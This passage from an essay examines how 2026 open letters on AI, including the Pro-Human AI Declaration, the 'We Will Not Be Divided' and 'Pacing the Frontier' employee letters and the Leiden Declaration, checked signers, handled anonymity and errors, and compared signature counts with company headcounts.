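*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a public website that lists many organisations and individuals, but it gives no total and does not describe how anyone checked the names. Among other things, the declaration demands human control over AI and legal liability for AI developers. Its organisers stress the breadth of their coalition, which includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A total would add little to that, and would be small compared with 134,015.

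It would also be wrong unless the list were cleaned up first. Marc Musse, a manager at Bosch, appears twice in identical words, as does Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition. The Transparency Coalition itself is also listed twice, and "Self" and "Humanity" are both listed as organisations. The Institute's duplicate filters either did not cover this list or did not work.

The list has an error near the top that no check on signatures would catch. It describes Mike Kubzansky, the chief executive of Omidyar Network, as also being a professor at Rice University and a member of two national academies. Those credentials belong to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, whose entry further down uses the same words. Someone presumably pasted them into the wrong line. There is no reason to doubt either signature, but a reader who looked up Kubzansky could easily have thought his was fake.

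Unlike the pause letter, the declaration let at least one signer state reservations. The Project Liberty Institute added a note under its name that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they could become policy.

Vardi, who told the MIT students in 2023 that he disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, signed this one without a comment.

### Anonymous signers at Google and OpenAI

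In February 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. After Anthropic refused, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to do the same. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signers withheld their names.

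The organisers confirmed that each signer worked at one of the two companies, using a company email address or other proof of employment, and then let signers choose whether to appear by name. They deleted anonymous signers' data within 24 hours. Unchecked anonymous signatures prove very little, but these count as verified because the organisers confirmed the most important fact, where each signer worked, even though readers never learn the anonymous signers' names.

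Employers can usually see what arrives in a work inbox, so a confirmation email sent there could expose a signer who asked to stay anonymous. Sending some other proof of employment avoids this, but the organisers then have to judge whether the document is real, which is slower and easier to get wrong.

Deleting the data protects signers against leaks, hackers and lawsuits, but after a day even the organisers can't recheck an anonymous signature, and they might not notice if the same person signed again. They could keep a scrambled version of each email address to compare with new ones, but company addresses follow simple patterns, so anyone who obtained the list could scramble every address in the staff directory the same way and look for matches. Scrambling the addresses with a secret key would prevent this, if the organisers kept the key safe or destroyed it once the letter closed.

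Engadget reported that all the signers were verified as current employees. For the anonymous half, readers have only the organisers' word for this. The organisers were outsiders who said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, so they had less reason than a campaign group to inflate the count. Letting a reporter inspect a random sample of the records before the 24 hours were up would have provided stronger evidence, but signers would have had to trust one more person.

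The organisers also published their mistakes. In one case an outsider got onto the list as "You guys are letting China Win", and the organisers removed the entry in less than ten minutes. The Institute has never released anything similar for the pause letter. With a public error log, readers can see roughly how often a check fails and how fast the organisers react. It also keeps critics from presenting a known error as a discovery.

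But the log can include only errors that somebody noticed. This prankster chose a conspicuous name. If the same person had got through the check and ticked the box for anonymity, the list would have shown one more anonymous employee, and probably nobody would have questioned the entry.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, in case that becomes necessary. Only verified employees of frontier AI companies could sign. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total had passed 1,200 by the following afternoon, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and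 Meta*, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

An outsider saved the list on the first evening. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, records 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, each with an employer. Nobody seems to have saved the pause letter's list on its first night. With a dated copy, anyone can see which names the organisers later removed. The copy doesn't help with the anonymous entries, because one "Anonymous — Google" is identical to another.

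Just under a quarter of the signers of the July letter were anonymous, compared with about half in February. The February signers were pressing their employers to defy the Pentagon, while several employers sided with the signers in July. Anthropic publicly supported the July letter and said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders had signed, which confirmed Amodei's signature independently of the organisers. Dozens of less senior people explained on the letter's website or on social media why they had signed, and 70 of the first day's signers left a public comment.

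The identity an organiser checks can differ from the one readers see. An OpenAI employee widely known by the pseudonym Roon appears under it in a list made up mostly of full names. Roon wrote that he had signed with his real name but that the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon", thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The change did no harm, since more readers know the pseudonym. A few other entries give a single name, such as "Shu" at Anthropic or "Jun" at Google, which colleagues may recognise but a reporter would struggle to trace.

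Restricting the letter to employees made false signatures harder to submit, but the group was loosely defined. The first day's list includes a consultant to Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation's head of AI resilience, and people at Microsoft, Amazon and two start-ups called Thinking Machines and Inherent. It also includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer at Meta. All of them may well have passed the check, but proof of employment does not show that someone works on the technology. Most readers who see a headline about "AI insiders" probably think of researchers.

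### Signatures set against headcounts

If only a defined group can sign a letter, readers can estimate what share of the group signed, which they could not do for the pause letter. Andrew Trask, who directs the non-profit OpenMined, did this for a later letter on its first evening. He searched the letter's web page for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. Thezvi reproduced his figures.

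| Company | Signers in akrolsmir's copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Trask's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,054 | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

The two counts may differ only because more people signed in between. But Trask's method could also count some signers twice. At least three entries in akrolsmir's copy contain "Google" more than once, usually because the person included "Google DeepMind" in their job title.

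The headcounts are even less precise because they come from self-reported LinkedIn data, which leaves out employees without a profile and includes some who have left. The Google row has a more serious flaw. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so 10,219 can only be DeepMind or something close to it, but the 199 signers include software engineers from elsewhere in Google and a security executive at Google Cloud. If many of the 199 work outside DeepMind, less than 1.9% of DeepMind's own staff signed.

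Even so, Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. The 4% figure doesn't measure support. The figures date from the first evening, when many employees may not have heard of the letter, and someone who hasn't signed may be busy, cautious or opposed. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, because far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

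A count of signatures is more informative when almost everyone in the group has had to decide whether to sign. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign. That was about 90% of the staff, so even a few dozen errors would not have changed the conclusion. One forum user noticed that only five of the ten people who wrote an OpenAI research paper had signed. Another pointed out that one of the ten had already left the company, so the correct count was five of nine. In a group that small, a single mistake about who belongs to it noticeably changes the result.

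### Showing the check beside the name

The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, another AI letter of 2026, is open to a wide public but shows readers whether and how each signer proved their identity. Its *Signatories* page lists 4,443 people. Some have a mark for ORCID, a system of identity numbers for researchers, some have one for a verified email address, and some have no mark. CAIS left weaker signatures off its list, while the Leiden page includes them and sceptical readers can count only the marked names.

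Anyone can register for an ORCID number, so the ORCID mark shows only that the signer controls a particular record. It is strong evidence if the record has twenty years of publications, but not if it was created last week. According to the Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* page, the email mark is for institutional addresses. Retired mathematicians and those between jobs may be unable to get it, but they can still sign. CAIS made signing harder for people in that position by insisting on work addresses.

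Signers confirm their email address through a link that works once and expires after 20 minutes, so a stranger who finds the message later has little chance of using it. The organisers warn that institutional mail filters sometimes hold back automated messages, so the link may have expired by the time a professor receives it. This probably happens most often to people with the most convincing addresses. They can request another link, though some will presumably give up, as some of CAIS's signers did.

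If a false name gets through, anyone can report it, anonymously if they wish, through a form on the Leiden Declaration's *Report* page. A moderator then reviews the entry, and the organisers aim to act within a few days. That is slow compared with the ten minutes in February, and a false signature from someone as famous as Altman could cause harm before then. But if reports removed names automatically, an opponent of the declaration could remove genuine signers by reporting them.
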